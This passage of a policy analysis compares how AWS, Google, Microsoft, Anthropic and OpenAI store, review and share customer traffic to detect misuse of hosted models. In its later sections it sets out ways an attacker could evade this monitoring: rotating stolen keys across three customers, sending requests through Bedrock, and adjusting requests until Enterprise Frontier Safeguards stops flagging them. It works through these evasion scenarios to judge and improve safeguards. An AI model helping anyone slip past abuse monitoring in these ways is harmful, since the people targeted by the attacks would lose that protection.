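The missing usage probably isn't typical, either. Companies in regulated industries have the strongest reasons to buy through a cloud company they already trust, so an index built from direct customers is likely to understate how much banks and hospitals use Claude. This also makes the studies a poor baseline for detecting misuse on Bedrock. To tell whether a hospital's questions about lethal doses are unusual, investigators would need to compare them with other hospitals' questions, and the studies include none sent through Bedrock.

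## What Amazon, Google and Microsoft store and what reaches the developer

A request that goes to a cloud company's servers may still leave a record that someone can search for misuse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each publish rules on what they store, how long they keep it and who may read it. This section covers the rules for ordinary models such as Claude Opus, because Anthropic's most capable models have had stricter rules since June 2026. The companies often rewrite these rules and sometimes drop a sentence without explanation, so the date of each version matters.

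### Amazon Bedrock

AWS runs Bedrock models in accounts that the models' developers can't access, and it stores no content from ordinary Claude models. Customers choose a retention setting for each region or project, but the setting only limits what AWS may keep. According to AWS's *Data retention*, as it stood on 23 November 2026, AWS keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8 even if the customer chooses the most permissive setting. AWS lists only the Fable family of Claude models as requiring retention, so newer ordinary models seem to follow the same rule as Opus 4.8.

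AWS still checks traffic automatically. In June 2026 it described classifiers that label prompts and outputs with a type of harm and a confidence level. AWS used the results to look for recurring behaviour, and no employee could read the text. If the thief from the earlier example stole the bank's AWS credentials instead of its Anthropic key, AWS might see that the bank's account had been flagged for hacking nine times in a week, but nobody there could read the nine requests to check whether the classifier was right.

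AWS can email the bank to ask about its use of Bedrock, and it can suspend the bank's access if nobody replies. The email goes to the address on the bank's AWS account, so the bank will see it only if someone reads that inbox.

The share of traffic that the classifiers cover is uncertain. On 4 November AWS stated only that Bedrock "may use" automated abuse detection, wording that allows AWS to check every request but doesn't commit it to checking any. AWS also described Bedrock as having "zero operator access", which means its staff can't read customers' content, with a few exceptions. One exception is that if AWS detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, it may block the request, keep the image for review and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse for such reports.

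AWS also makes an exception for OpenAI's proprietary models, keeping their flagged traffic for up to 30 days so that software can examine it again outside the live exchange. This does not apply to four gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI has published. AWS mentions no human review of flagged OpenAI traffic, although it allows its employees to review flagged traffic from Fable.

Keeping only flagged traffic would be enough to catch the account in the earlier example that drew one weak flag every three days, but not to find misuse the classifier missed.

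AWS stores and processes the flagged traffic and doesn't share it with developers, so OpenAI doesn't receive it. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported an exception for Anthropic's newest models, but by 23 November AWS said it shared no content with any developer.

It is harder to tell whether developers receive classifier scores. In June AWS wrote that it "may compile and share classifier metrics with third-party model providers". By 4 November it had removed that sentence. The new version of the page rules out sharing retained content with developers but doesn't mention metrics. AWS may have stopped sharing metrics, or it may have shortened the page and kept sharing them under private contracts.

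Even in the June version, AWS promised developers little, because it didn't say whether the metrics identified customers. Anthropic could use a monthly total of hacking flags across Bedrock to estimate how much suspicious traffic there was. But it would need to know which accounts the flags came from to notice that someone it had banned was now using Claude through Bedrock.

### Google's Agent Platform

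Google Cloud sells access to models through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Google runs its own Gemini models there, along with the Google-managed version of Claude.

For most Gemini models, Google starts an abuse log only after its classifiers find something suspicious. It may then log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, according to Google Cloud's rules as of 23 November 2026. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them, and Google can suspend customers who don't fix the problem. Customers can't use their own encryption keys to block Google's access to the log.

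Google keeps its log for 90 days, three times as long as AWS keeps flagged OpenAI traffic. But the log can start too late to include the thief's first question about remote-access software, if that question didn't look suspicious. Google's rule for these models mentions only prompts, while its rules for more advanced models cover both prompts and responses. A reviewer may therefore see the thief's questions but not Gemini's answers.

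Google stores some content for other purposes. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* of 29 November, Google caches Gemini traffic for up to 24 hours to answer requests faster. When a customer connects a model to Google Maps, Google keeps the prompts and outputs for 30 days, but only to produce the answers and fix faults. Under those terms, someone investigating misuse couldn't use either set of data.

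Under a rule specific to one Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google may log all the model's prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. Software turns them into "anonymized shingles". In text analysis, shingles are short overlapping runs of words, and comparing them shows whether two texts are nearly the same. The comparison could reveal that an attacker was sending hundreds of variations of one prompt, without anyone reading them.

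Google doesn't make clear whether it logs ordinary Claude traffic. It says its abuse monitoring systems enforce Anthropic's terms for customers who use Claude, which suggests it could log flagged Claude prompts too. But in September 2025 Google Cloud explicitly limited this logging to Google's large language models. In November it put the 90-day rule under a heading about Google's own models, and its zero-retention page also describes the logging as being for Google models. Most likely, Google's classifiers check ordinary Claude traffic but Google keeps no abuse log of it.

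In either case, Anthropic apparently doesn't receive the content. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, Sondre (2026) quoted Anthropic's documentation for the Cowork application. Anthropic promised there that "no conversation data" would reach the company, but only for customers who ran Claude through Vertex or Bedrock.

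Google keeps much more data than Amazon from the use of OpenAI's flagship models. By default, it logs all prompts, uploaded files and responses for up to 30 days, whether or not a classifier has flagged them. Amazon may keep only a partial record for the same model.

OpenAI may also be able to use Google's log. Under Google's addendum for advanced models, both Google and the model's developer use automated tools to search logged traffic for abuse. Google doesn't explain whether OpenAI receives the results or whether its employees can read the exchanges behind them. Google also gives conflicting locations for the log. On its abuse monitoring page, it promises to store the log in the region the customer selected, but on its zero-retention page it gives the location as the United States.

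### OpenAI's models on Azure

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure and doesn't make prompts or answers available to OpenAI. It describes its own monitoring in more detail than AWS or Google do. In April 2026 Microsoft said that classifiers score prompts and answers for harmful content. A second system then analyses the customer's behaviour over time, including how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts count as a sign of intent, so an attacker who tried 300 variations of a refused prompt should stand out.

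Microsoft may then take a sample of the suspicious exchanges for an AI model to review. A person may read them if the model's result is too uncertain or the model isn't available. These human reviewers are Microsoft employees who need a manager's approval for access. They must be located in the European Economic Area if the customer's model is deployed there. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

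Microsoft stores exchanges for human review in the region the customer has chosen, but it doesn't say for how long. It doesn't store exchanges for automated review, so if the reviewing model wrongly classifies an exchange as harmless, an investigator may have nothing to look at later.

Microsoft's account of this process ends with the customer. It doesn't mention telling OpenAI that it has found abuse or suspended someone.

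Developers of some other models that Microsoft hosts can learn a little more. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older version of the Foundry portal, says that Microsoft doesn't share prompts and outputs with these developers but may give them customers' contact details and usage volumes so that they can contact customers about the model. This seems designed for sales and support, but it could also help developers spot stolen credentials. A developer that saw a bank's usage rise tenfold could at least call the bank, although Microsoft doesn't say how quickly the figures arrive.

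### Opting out of abuse logging

Customers can avoid some of this logging, and this is usually easiest for large companies. Azure customers can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which stops Microsoft from storing flagged exchanges or letting employees read them. Microsoft offers this only to customers who have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for some advanced models.

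Automated review may continue for these customers, but it examines each exchange as it happens and doesn't store it. If it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access and ask the customer to turn human review back on. As early as July 2025, Microsoft warned that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. Less accurate detection could also hurt innocent customers. For example, if the classifiers kept flagging a hospital's toxicology department, no reviewer at Microsoft could read the exchanges and clear the department.

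Google by default exempts customers from abuse logging on most Gemini models if they have a master agreement, a contract that large companies typically negotiate with Google. In 2025 it instead exempted customers that it billed by invoice, which also favoured larger companies.

Other Google customers could previously request an exemption through an online form. Google Cloud still linked to the form on 25 August 2026 but had removed the link by 23 November. Google may still grant exemptions privately, but small customers can no longer find out how to request one from its abuse monitoring page.

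Google Cloud customers that want zero data retention (ZDR) for OpenAI's flagship models need OpenAI's approval. Their Google account team sends the request to OpenAI, and customers that already have ZDR on OpenAI's own API must apply again. If OpenAI agrees, Google keeps only operational data such as token counts and response times. AWS also offers ZDR for OpenAI's models and decides on each account and model "in coordination with the model provider". OpenAI may therefore know which of these customers asked for ZDR but almost nothing about how they use its models.

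These opt-outs make the stored records less representative, because large companies are the customers most likely to be missing. A thief may also prefer a large company's credentials, since heavy use of its account looks normal and the host may not be storing any of the content.

### The services Anthropic runs for cloud customers

Anthropic can see much more when a cloud customer uses a service that Anthropic operates. Claude Platform on AWS, for example, follows the same rules on retention and zero data retention (ZDR) as Anthropic's own API.

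Bedrock customers don't need an account with Anthropic, but customers of Claude Platform on AWS have to create one and accept Anthropic's usage policy. As of 13 November 2026, Anthropic asked for the organisation's name, type, country and intended use at sign-up. If the bank wrote that it planned to summarise loan contracts, an investigator at Anthropic could compare that with a sudden series of questions about remote-access software.

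A customer that already buys directly from Anthropic can't convert its existing account, so it ends up with two. Anthropic could presumably match them by name, but the new account has no usage history, so for the first few weeks it would be harder to tell what is normal for the customer on that account.

Each response on Claude Platform on AWS carries two request identifiers, one for AWS's records and one for Anthropic's. Foundry has a similar pair for Microsoft and Anthropic. If the companies cooperate on an investigation, they can use the identifiers to find the same request in both sets of records.

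In April 2026 Microsoft told customers who use Claude in Foundry that it would give Anthropic their contact details and usage volume. Anthropic can therefore find out who is behind a suspicious account even though Microsoft checks the login.

Anthropic's retention period for content from Foundry is less clear. In April a Microsoft Q&A moderator told a customer that public documentation didn't define what was retained or for how long, and that the provider's terms governed this. On 26 November Anthropic's guide to Foundry still described storing flagged content without giving a period. The standard 30-day limit for unflagged API content may apply, but the guide doesn't confirm it.

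Accounts also differ on where flagged content goes. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* concluded from Microsoft's documentation that flagged content could leave Azure for review by Anthropic's safety team, even when the customer had chosen Azure hosting, which is available only for some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. According to Anthropic's November guide, Anthropic stores this content on Azure. Both could be accurate, since an employee elsewhere can open a file stored on Azure. Either way, Anthropic sees the content.

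InfoQ quoted someone working with a large Dutch bank that didn't allow Claude through Foundry because of how the service handled data. If the bank's privacy rules led it to use Bedrock instead, Anthropic would be unable to monitor traffic that it could have monitored on Foundry.

Anthropic recommends that customers on Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS keep their own activity logs for at least 30 days, but many may not have useful logs. On Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's audit service, CloudTrail, records requests to the model only if the customer turns that on and pays extra. Google's platform can save prompts and responses to the customer's own database, but this feature is also off by default. The customer's log matters most for ordinary Claude traffic on Bedrock, where it could be the only record of what a thief asked Claude.

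### What the public documents leave out

All these rules come from customer documents about data handling, which don't cover what the hosts and developers have promised each other in private contracts. Anthropic's contract with AWS could require AWS to report every customer it suspends for misusing Claude, or to send regular totals of classifier flags, or it could require no reporting at all.

The companies discuss individual customers in some situations, since OpenAI approves ZDR requests from Google's customers. But the abuse monitoring rules that AWS, Google and Microsoft publish don't commit any of them to telling a developer when they suspend a customer for misuse. If Microsoft suspended someone for using an OpenAI model to write malware, that person could open a ChatGPT account the same day, and OpenAI would have no warning unless a private agreement required Microsoft to give one.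 The same problem arises if Anthropic bans an account and its owner moves to Bedrock.

It is also unclear whose classifiers run on Bedrock. AWS copies the software each developer uses to run its models into the deployment accounts, but it doesn't say whether that software includes Anthropic's classifiers. If it does, they could block dangerous requests there, even though Anthropic would never see the scores.

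The documents also give no figures for how many requests the hosts flag, how many exchanges their employees read or how many customers they suspend. Much of the wording covers only what the companies are allowed to do, so a company that "may" log suspicious prompts for 90 days might do so thousands of times a day or almost never.

### Why the operator matters more than the cloud brand

The table shows the default rules for each service in the latest available documentation, before any individually approved opt-out. It leaves out Anthropic's most capable models and the special handling of child sexual abuse material.

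| Service | Runs the model | Content kept for abuse monitoring | Who may review it | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | None | Nobody, after the request | No content; unclear whether AWS still shares classifier metrics |
| OpenAI's proprietary models in Bedrock | AWS | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's software | No content; unclear for classifier metrics |
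| Most Gemini models on Agent Platform | Google | Prompts after a flag, up to 90 days; none under a master agreement | Authorised Google employees | Google is the developer |
| Claude on Agent Platform (Google managed) | Google | Probably none | Unclear | Apparently no content |
| OpenAI's flagship models on Agent Platform | Google | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google employees (flagged prompts); Google's and the developer's automated tools | Unclear what OpenAI's tools pass back |
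| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Exchanges for human review; period not published | Microsoft employees | No content; no published commitment to report abuse |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Flagged content; period not given in the Foundry guide | Anthropic | Flagged content, classifier scores, identifiers and usage data |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Content, normally up to 30 days; longer if flagged | Anthropic | Content and metadata |

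What the developer sees depends more on which company operates the model than on which cloud sells it. AWS sells the same Opus models through Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, but Anthropic can read requests only on the second service. OpenAI's flagship models on Google are a partial exception, because OpenAI's tools may be able to search logs on servers that Google operates.

Users of Microsoft's products can find it hard to tell whether OpenAI receives their prompts. In July 2026, Microsoft told customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, that OpenAI would operate some of the models behind it, starting with GPT-5.6 (*OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*). Microsoft distinguished these from the OpenAI models it operates itself on Azure. OpenAI could therefore process one employee's prompts and never receive a colleague's, even though both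 use an OpenAI model through Microsoft.

A customer can also switch between operators automatically. Anthropic tells customers that they can use both Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock, and send requests to one when the other fails. If the bank used Bedrock as its backup, the requests it sent there during outages would not appear in Anthropic's records. A thief whose stolen AWS credentials worked on both services could stay out of those records by using Bedrock from the start.

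## Anthropic's 2026 retention rule and the move to customer-held records

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring copies of requests that other companies' servers had answered, but only for its most capable models. By October Amazon was keeping those copies itself and Anthropic no longer received them. In November Anthropic began letting some customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, where its employees can't read them.

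### The June rule

On 9 June Anthropic named Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as its first Covered Models, its label for models capable enough to need extra conditions. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is on general sale, while Mythos is open only to partners that Anthropic approves. Anthropic required all prompts and outputs for both models to be stored for 30 days, on every channel, so that automated systems could look for attacks spread over many requests.

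Until then, how long Anthropic kept a business customer's content had depended mainly on the customer's contract, but now it also depended on the model. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to its list of Covered Models on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It says a model may become a Covered Model when it crosses certain capability thresholds, but the list doesn't give the thresholds, so a bank can't tell in advance whether the next Claude model will fall under the rule. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic exempted the latest version of Opus.

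The rule affected customers with zero data retention (ZDR), including those who reached Claude through a cloud company. It changed nothing for people using Claude's consumer apps or for businesses on standard terms, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. On Anthropic's own API, ZDR customers could turn on retention in one workspace without changing the others. In Microsoft Foundry, they had to set up a separate Azure subscription.

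On Amazon Bedrock, AWS blocked customers' requests to Fable until they chose a setting called provider_data_share. By choosing it, a customer instructed AWS to keep its prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and share them with Anthropic. Many customers had picked Bedrock because the developer did not see this data there. They were unlikely to agree to the setting by accident, because AWS had no button for it at launch and they had to send a command to AWS's API.

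Even then, Anthropic wouldn't have seen everything. It could have had a record of a question that Fable's classifiers declined, but the customer could put the same question to Opus 4.8, and AWS didn't share Opus's answer with Anthropic.

### What customers objected to

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI models solve unfamiliar puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic, the company being tested, would then have held a copy of its private questions.

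Banks and hospitals objected to the work of adding another company that holds their data, which Anthropic reports would include notifying all their own customers. A bank that held the encryption key would still have to do this work, because Anthropic would still be storing the data.

Customers also had to trust Anthropic's judgment about what counted as misuse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* complains that neither company has disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe. Those criteria matter to customers such as penetration testers and toxicologists, whose normal work can look like misuse.

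A court can also override a promise to delete data after 30 days. In 2025, during *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. The case is probably the best argument for ZDR over a short retention period, because OpenAI could have followed its own policy and still ended up holding the logs.

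But ZDR can harm people who never agreed to it. If a thief uses the bank's key to break into a hospital's network, the hospital had no say in whether anyone kept a record of the thief's requests. The borrowers whose details are in the loan contracts had no say either. Anthropic designed its replacement for the June rule with more than 100 customers, which Help Net Security described as a self-selected group of large buyers. Large buyers will speak up for their own and their clients' confidentiality, but the targets of an attack are harder to consult.

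### Amazon takes over the review

AWS replaced provider_data_share with a setting called aws_review sometime between June, when it still required sharing with Anthropic, and October. AWS hasn't published the date of the change.

Under aws_review, AWS keeps all Fable prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and examines them with software. Its employees may read some of them, and Anthropic receives no content. AWS's two descriptions of this human review differ slightly. Its abuse detection page limits the review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, while its retention page says AWS may review Fable data "on any request".

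AWS says it does this because the developer requires human review as a condition of access to the model. Anthropic can therefore make AWS look for misuse, but it can't see the exchanges AWS reviews. AWS doesn't commit on either page to telling Anthropic what its reviewers conclude. Anthropic still decides which Bedrock customers can have zero data retention on Claude models.

The Bedrock settings now form a scale, from least to most permissive:

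none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share

A customer's setting is the most the customer will allow, and a model is available only if that setting meets the model's minimum. Fable's minimum is aws_review, so only customers on aws_review or provider_data_share can use it. Opus 4.8 works on any of the four settings.

Suppose the bank sets its whole account to "none" but gives its security team a separate project set to aws_review. The project's setting overrides the account's, so the security team can use Fable, and AWS keeps those exchanges. If the team also uses Opus 4.8 in that project, AWS doesn't keep the Opus exchanges. The loan-contract tool runs in a project with no setting of its own, so it inherits "none". If someone tries to switch that tool to Fable, AWS returns an error. The bank can also prevent its staff from choosing a more permissive setting anywhere in the company.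 A bank that uses Bedrock in both Frankfurt and Virginia has to choose its account setting separately in each region.

Customers who chose provider_data_share in June don't need to change anything. That setting ranks above aws_review, so Fable keeps working, and AWS says it doesn't share content with developers "today". But if AWS resumed sharing, it would already have these customers' permission. An auditor who checked the bank's settings might also wrongly conclude that Anthropic was receiving its prompts.

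AWS doesn't say how much content it sent to Anthropic before the change, if any. Anthropic should have deleted most of it after 30 days, but under its general policy it could keep flagged exchanges until 2028.

The new arrangement probably answered the banks' main complaint, since Amazon already held much of their data. It also hurt safety less than it may seem. AWS can search a month of Fable requests across all its customers who don't have ZDR, far more than it can do for ordinary Claude models. But Anthropic lost the ability to compare those requests with the ones on its own API.

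### Whether Google sends content to Anthropic

Google and Anthropic publicly disagree about how customer data is handled on Google Cloud. In August, Google Cloud told customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 that they "must enable sharing this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring". In October, Anthropic told customers that the retained data stays in Google Cloud. Google's instruction was still in place in November.

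Most likely, the content now stays with Google and the instruction is left over from June. The instruction names only the two June models, although Google's logging rules on the same page cover every version of Fable and Mythos. Between August and November, the start of the passage changed from "For Anthropic Claude Fable 5" to "For Anthropic Anthropic's Claude Fable 5", apparently through an automatic replacement that nobody proofread. AWS also had a sharing requirement in June and has since dropped it.

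Both companies could also be right. By November Google Cloud allowed developers' automated tools to search these logs, which it hadn't mentioned in August. Anthropic's software may be able to search the logs without their leaving Google's servers. Google could reasonably call that sharing, and Anthropic could reasonably say the data stays put. In that case Anthropic would learn whatever its tools report back, and neither company has said what that is. A cautious customer would assume it has permitted sharing, whether or not any takes place.

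Google's right to keep this traffic comes from a contract, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which an authorised person at the customer must accept once for each project. It applies whatever the customer chose earlier about abuse monitoring. The May 2026 version let Google store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 60 days and have software or, where necessary, authorised staff review them. Since at least August, Google's abuse monitoring page has given the period as 30 days. That month Google Cloud also promised 30 days' notice before bringing any generally available feature under the addendum.

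The addendum also covers some use of ordinary Claude models. If a customer in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program turns on an "advanced AI" option for recent Opus and Sonnet models, Google logs everything. Without that option, the addendum doesn't cover those models. This seems sensible because it limits the extra logging to customers doing sensitive cybersecurity work.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

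Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta on 23 November. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had already tried it privately. EFS is available only to customers that Anthropic considers eligible, and Microsoft Foundry didn't support it at launch.

Suppose the bank's security team uses Fable on Bedrock under EFS. The bank sets aside storage in its own Amazon account and creates an encryption key it controls. When an engineer asks Fable to look for weaknesses in a program, real-time classifiers check the request as usual. AWS then moves the exchange into the bank's storage and deletes its temporary copy. The bank has to keep the record for 30 days and pays Amazon for the space.

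The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The bank decides who can access the storage and keeps the audit log. But Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the records are in a protected format that the bank's staff can't read directly.

Monitoring software then analyzes many exchanges together. It checks for attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. Anthropic supplies the software, but on Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs it. All the data stays inside that company's environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining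 your data* (2026). The cloud company's employees can't read the exchanges either, so a Bedrock customer who moves to EFS is also no longer subject to Amazon's human review.

It isn't clear how much the software reads at once. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, described the process to Metz as occasional 15-minute scans, which could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. Anthropic has also said that the software analyses a "rolling window", but in September it didn't say how long the window was. The length matters because a seven-day window would miss the account in the earlier example, which took 13 days to show a pattern, even though the bank still had all the records.

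When the software finds a possible problem, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged exchanges, but none of their text. The bank can feed Safety Cases into the system it already uses for security alerts. Its staff then investigate and report back to Anthropic. They presumably look up the exchanges in the bank's own logs or through some controlled tool, since they can't read the stored records directly.

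Anthropic's own alert comes with what Abdullahi calls monitoring metadata, but press accounts of EFS don't list its contents. Anthropic could call the bank or suspend the account if the metadata includes the customer's name, the account and the type of harm, but could do little more than count cases if it includes only the type of harm. The metadata could also differ on Bedrock, where Amazon runs the software.

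On Anthropic's own platform, EFS applies to requests sent through the Messages API, the standard way for programs to use Claude. According to Exame, it doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or Claude Managed Agents sessions, so customers who use those features may still leave data with Anthropic.

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on 2 December that regulated businesses could also run Claude inside their own data centres. Any monitoring there depends on software running in a building the customer controls.

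### The temporary exemption

From September, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 so that they didn't have to wait for EFS, and in November it extended the offer to Fable 5.2. Some companies that build products on Claude can pass the exemption on to their own business customers. On Bedrock, AWS set the exemption to end on 31 December 2026.

For these customers, the exemption removed the protection that the June rule had introduced. Anthropic had no Covered Models in the spring, but in the autumn some of its largest customers were using Fable without anyone keeping a searchable record, which Anthropic had said was unsafe. The real-time classifiers were the only remaining protection. If someone had stolen one of these customers' keys in October, investigators who discovered the theft in November would have had no stored exchanges to read.

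How serious this was depends on how many customers had the exemption and how much they used Fable. Anthropic hasn't published either figure. The companies that helped design EFS included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally important, so the number of exempt customers could be large.

### When the customer is the problem

EFS works best when the customer is a victim. If a thief uses a key stolen from a bank, the Safety Case goes to the people who can cancel the key and who know that nobody at the bank should be researching a hospital's network at three in the morning. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer would have had to work out that the key was stolen and then find the right person to call. But EFS depends on the bank having someone watch the alerts, including on weekends, because an unread flag won't stop the thief.

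A dishonest employee is harder to catch. The bank knows more than Anthropic about what each employee is supposed to be doing, so it should usually be better at spotting a dishonest one, unless that employee helps handle the alerts. Security engineers are the staff most likely to have a reason to ask Fable about hacking, and also the most likely to receive the Safety Cases. The bank could send the cases to a separate compliance team, much as banks have one group of employees check another group's trades. Anthropic's own alert would also help if it led Anthropic to ask why a case had closed so quickly.

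If the customer itself is malicious, EFS sends the warning to the attacker. The Safety Case also lists which exchanges the software noticed, so the attacker could keep changing its approach until EFS stopped producing Safety Cases. Anthropic would see an alert, but if it asked for an explanation, the attacker could call the work an authorised security test. Anthropic would then have to either accept that explanation or suspend a paying customer based on metadata.

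Whether this happens depends mostly on how Anthropic chooses eligible customers. A criminal group would have trouble posing as Bridgewater, but it might be able to buy a small company with a clean history. The real-time classifiers would still block the most obviously dangerous requests.

### A campaign across three customers

Now suppose the thief rotates between keys from three companies that use EFS. As before, the thief triggers one weak flag every three days, and an investigator needs five flagged exchanges to recognise the project. Each company gets a flag only every nine days, so the first company gets them on days 1, 10, 19 and 28. It deletes the exchange from day 1 on day 31, before its next flag on day 37. None of the three companies ever holds more than four flagged exchanges at once. An investigator who could see all three companies' records would have had five by day 13.

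The example assumes that the software looks at each customer separately, which isn't certain. In September Anthropic said that EFS would offer the safety of monitoring "across time and accounts", which could mean several accounts at one bank or accounts at different companies. To compare companies, the software would have to take something out of each company's storage, such as a summary of what it found. Anthropic hasn't described it doing so, and it would be surprising if the banks had agreed to that without anyone mentioning it.

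Anthropic might notice alerts from three companies in the same month, but without the text it couldn't tell that all three involved the same target. The companies could share what they knew only if they knew about each other. This is the clearest loss in moving from Anthropic's own storage to EFS, and Anthropic cited this kind of attack to justify the June rule.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes EFS as offering "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That overstates it, because ZDR leaves no stored copies, while EFS keeps a month of copies in the customer's account. The customer at least chooses where they are stored and who can access them. EFS is less private than ZDR but seems clearly safer. Compared with letting Anthropic hold everything, it seems clearly more private but is less safe.

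### OpenAI's approach

Anthropic had worried that competitors wouldn't follow its June rule, and OpenAI didn't. On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a monitoring system designed to work with ZDR. Anthropic announced EFS 13 days later. OpenAI's announcement may have hurried Anthropic but can't have prompted EFS, which Anthropic had already spent months designing with the banks.

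PSP is similar to EFS. The customer keeps the content, automated systems look for patterns across it, and OpenAI's employees can't read it even after those systems flag it. But OpenAI has been more open about what it learns. It receives the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can send it the relevant text.

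By November OpenAI listed ZDR and ZDR with PSP as separate options, so some approved customers may have plain ZDR, with no monitoring across requests. OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, with written notice, and replace it with "Private Retention" or "Safety Retention". Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted content on its own systems but lets people read it only if the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its employees can read exchanges that its classifiers have flagged.

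| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who can read flagged exchanges | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable on Anthropic's API, standard terms | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Content |
| Fable on Bedrock, aws_review | AWS | AWS reviewers | No content |
| Fable with EFS | The customer | The customer's staff | An alert and unspecified metadata |
| Fable with temporary ZDR | Nobody | Nobody | Real-time classifier results on Anthropic-run services |
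| OpenAI API, ZDR with PSP | The customer | The customer's staff | Category and severity of the alert |
| OpenAI API, Safety Retention | OpenAI (flagged exchanges) | OpenAI reviewers | Flagged content |

Anthropic stores content from its most capable models by default and exempts customers it trusts, while OpenAI lets approved customers go without storage unless it suspects them. OpenAI's approach is better for innocent customers, since most of them never have to hand anything over. But by the time OpenAI has a reason to start storing a customer's content, the earlier exchanges may be gone, and its written notice gives a malicious customer the chance to behave or leave. The notice does less harm if the problem is a stolen key, because it goes to the customer rather than the thief.

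### Other ways to learn from traffic without receiving it

The easiest improvement would be for hosts to send developers monthly totals of how many requests each model answered, how many the classifiers flagged for each type of harm, and how many of those a reviewer confirmed as misuse. If hacking flags on Fable rose from 40 in one month to 400 in the next, Anthropic would know to look for a new attack or a broken classifier. The host could also report the number of accounts involved, which would help Anthropic tell whether one thief or 400 engineers had caused the rise. The privacy risk is low as long as the host avoids publishing totals for very small groups, because a figure such as "two flags from hospitals in Iceland" could identify someone.

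Totals can't connect a thief's activity at three companies, but hosts could do so by exchanging scrambled identifiers. Each host would run details such as a suspicious network address through the same secret formula, which always turns the same address into the same code. Two hosts with matching codes would know they had seen the same address, without revealing the rest of their records. This wouldn't catch a thief who changed addresses each time.

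Confidential computing could go further by running a program in memory that the processor encrypts, so even the machine's owner can't see the data inside. With a related technique, remote attestation, the hardware produces a signed statement of which program is running. The bank could set its encryption key to unlock only for a monitoring program it had approved, which would give it some evidence that the promised program was the one running. Monitoring software has to decrypt the exchanges to read them, even if no employee can, so without such evidence a customer has to take the developer's word for what program is reading them.

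In principle, several banks could approve the same program and let it search all their records together, releasing only the matches. That would deal with the case of the three stolen keys without showing any bank's records to anyone else. Every bank would have to trust the program and the chip it ran on, and would probably want to know exactly what counted as a match.

These systems are difficult to run. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the problems that the people who build these systems for OpenAI have yet to solve. Updates are awkward because any change to the monitoring program changes its signature. If Anthropic discovers a new kind of attack and improves its classifier that night, the new version can't use the bank's key until the bank approves it. The bank could agree in advance to accept any version that Anthropic signs,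 but it would then have to trust Anthropic again.

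## Government and classified use

A bank can keep its prompts from a developer by choosing the right cloud service, and a government can go further by running the model on a network that the developer's staff can't reach. Outsiders rarely learn how these arrangements work. But in 2026 Anthropic sued the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and had to explain to judges how little it could see of the government's use of its models.

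### From ordinary accounts to classified networks

Many agencies use AI models through ordinary accounts, and the developer sees as much of their use as it would of a company's. Anthropic can read flagged requests from an agency that buys Claude directly, but not from one that uses Bedrock.

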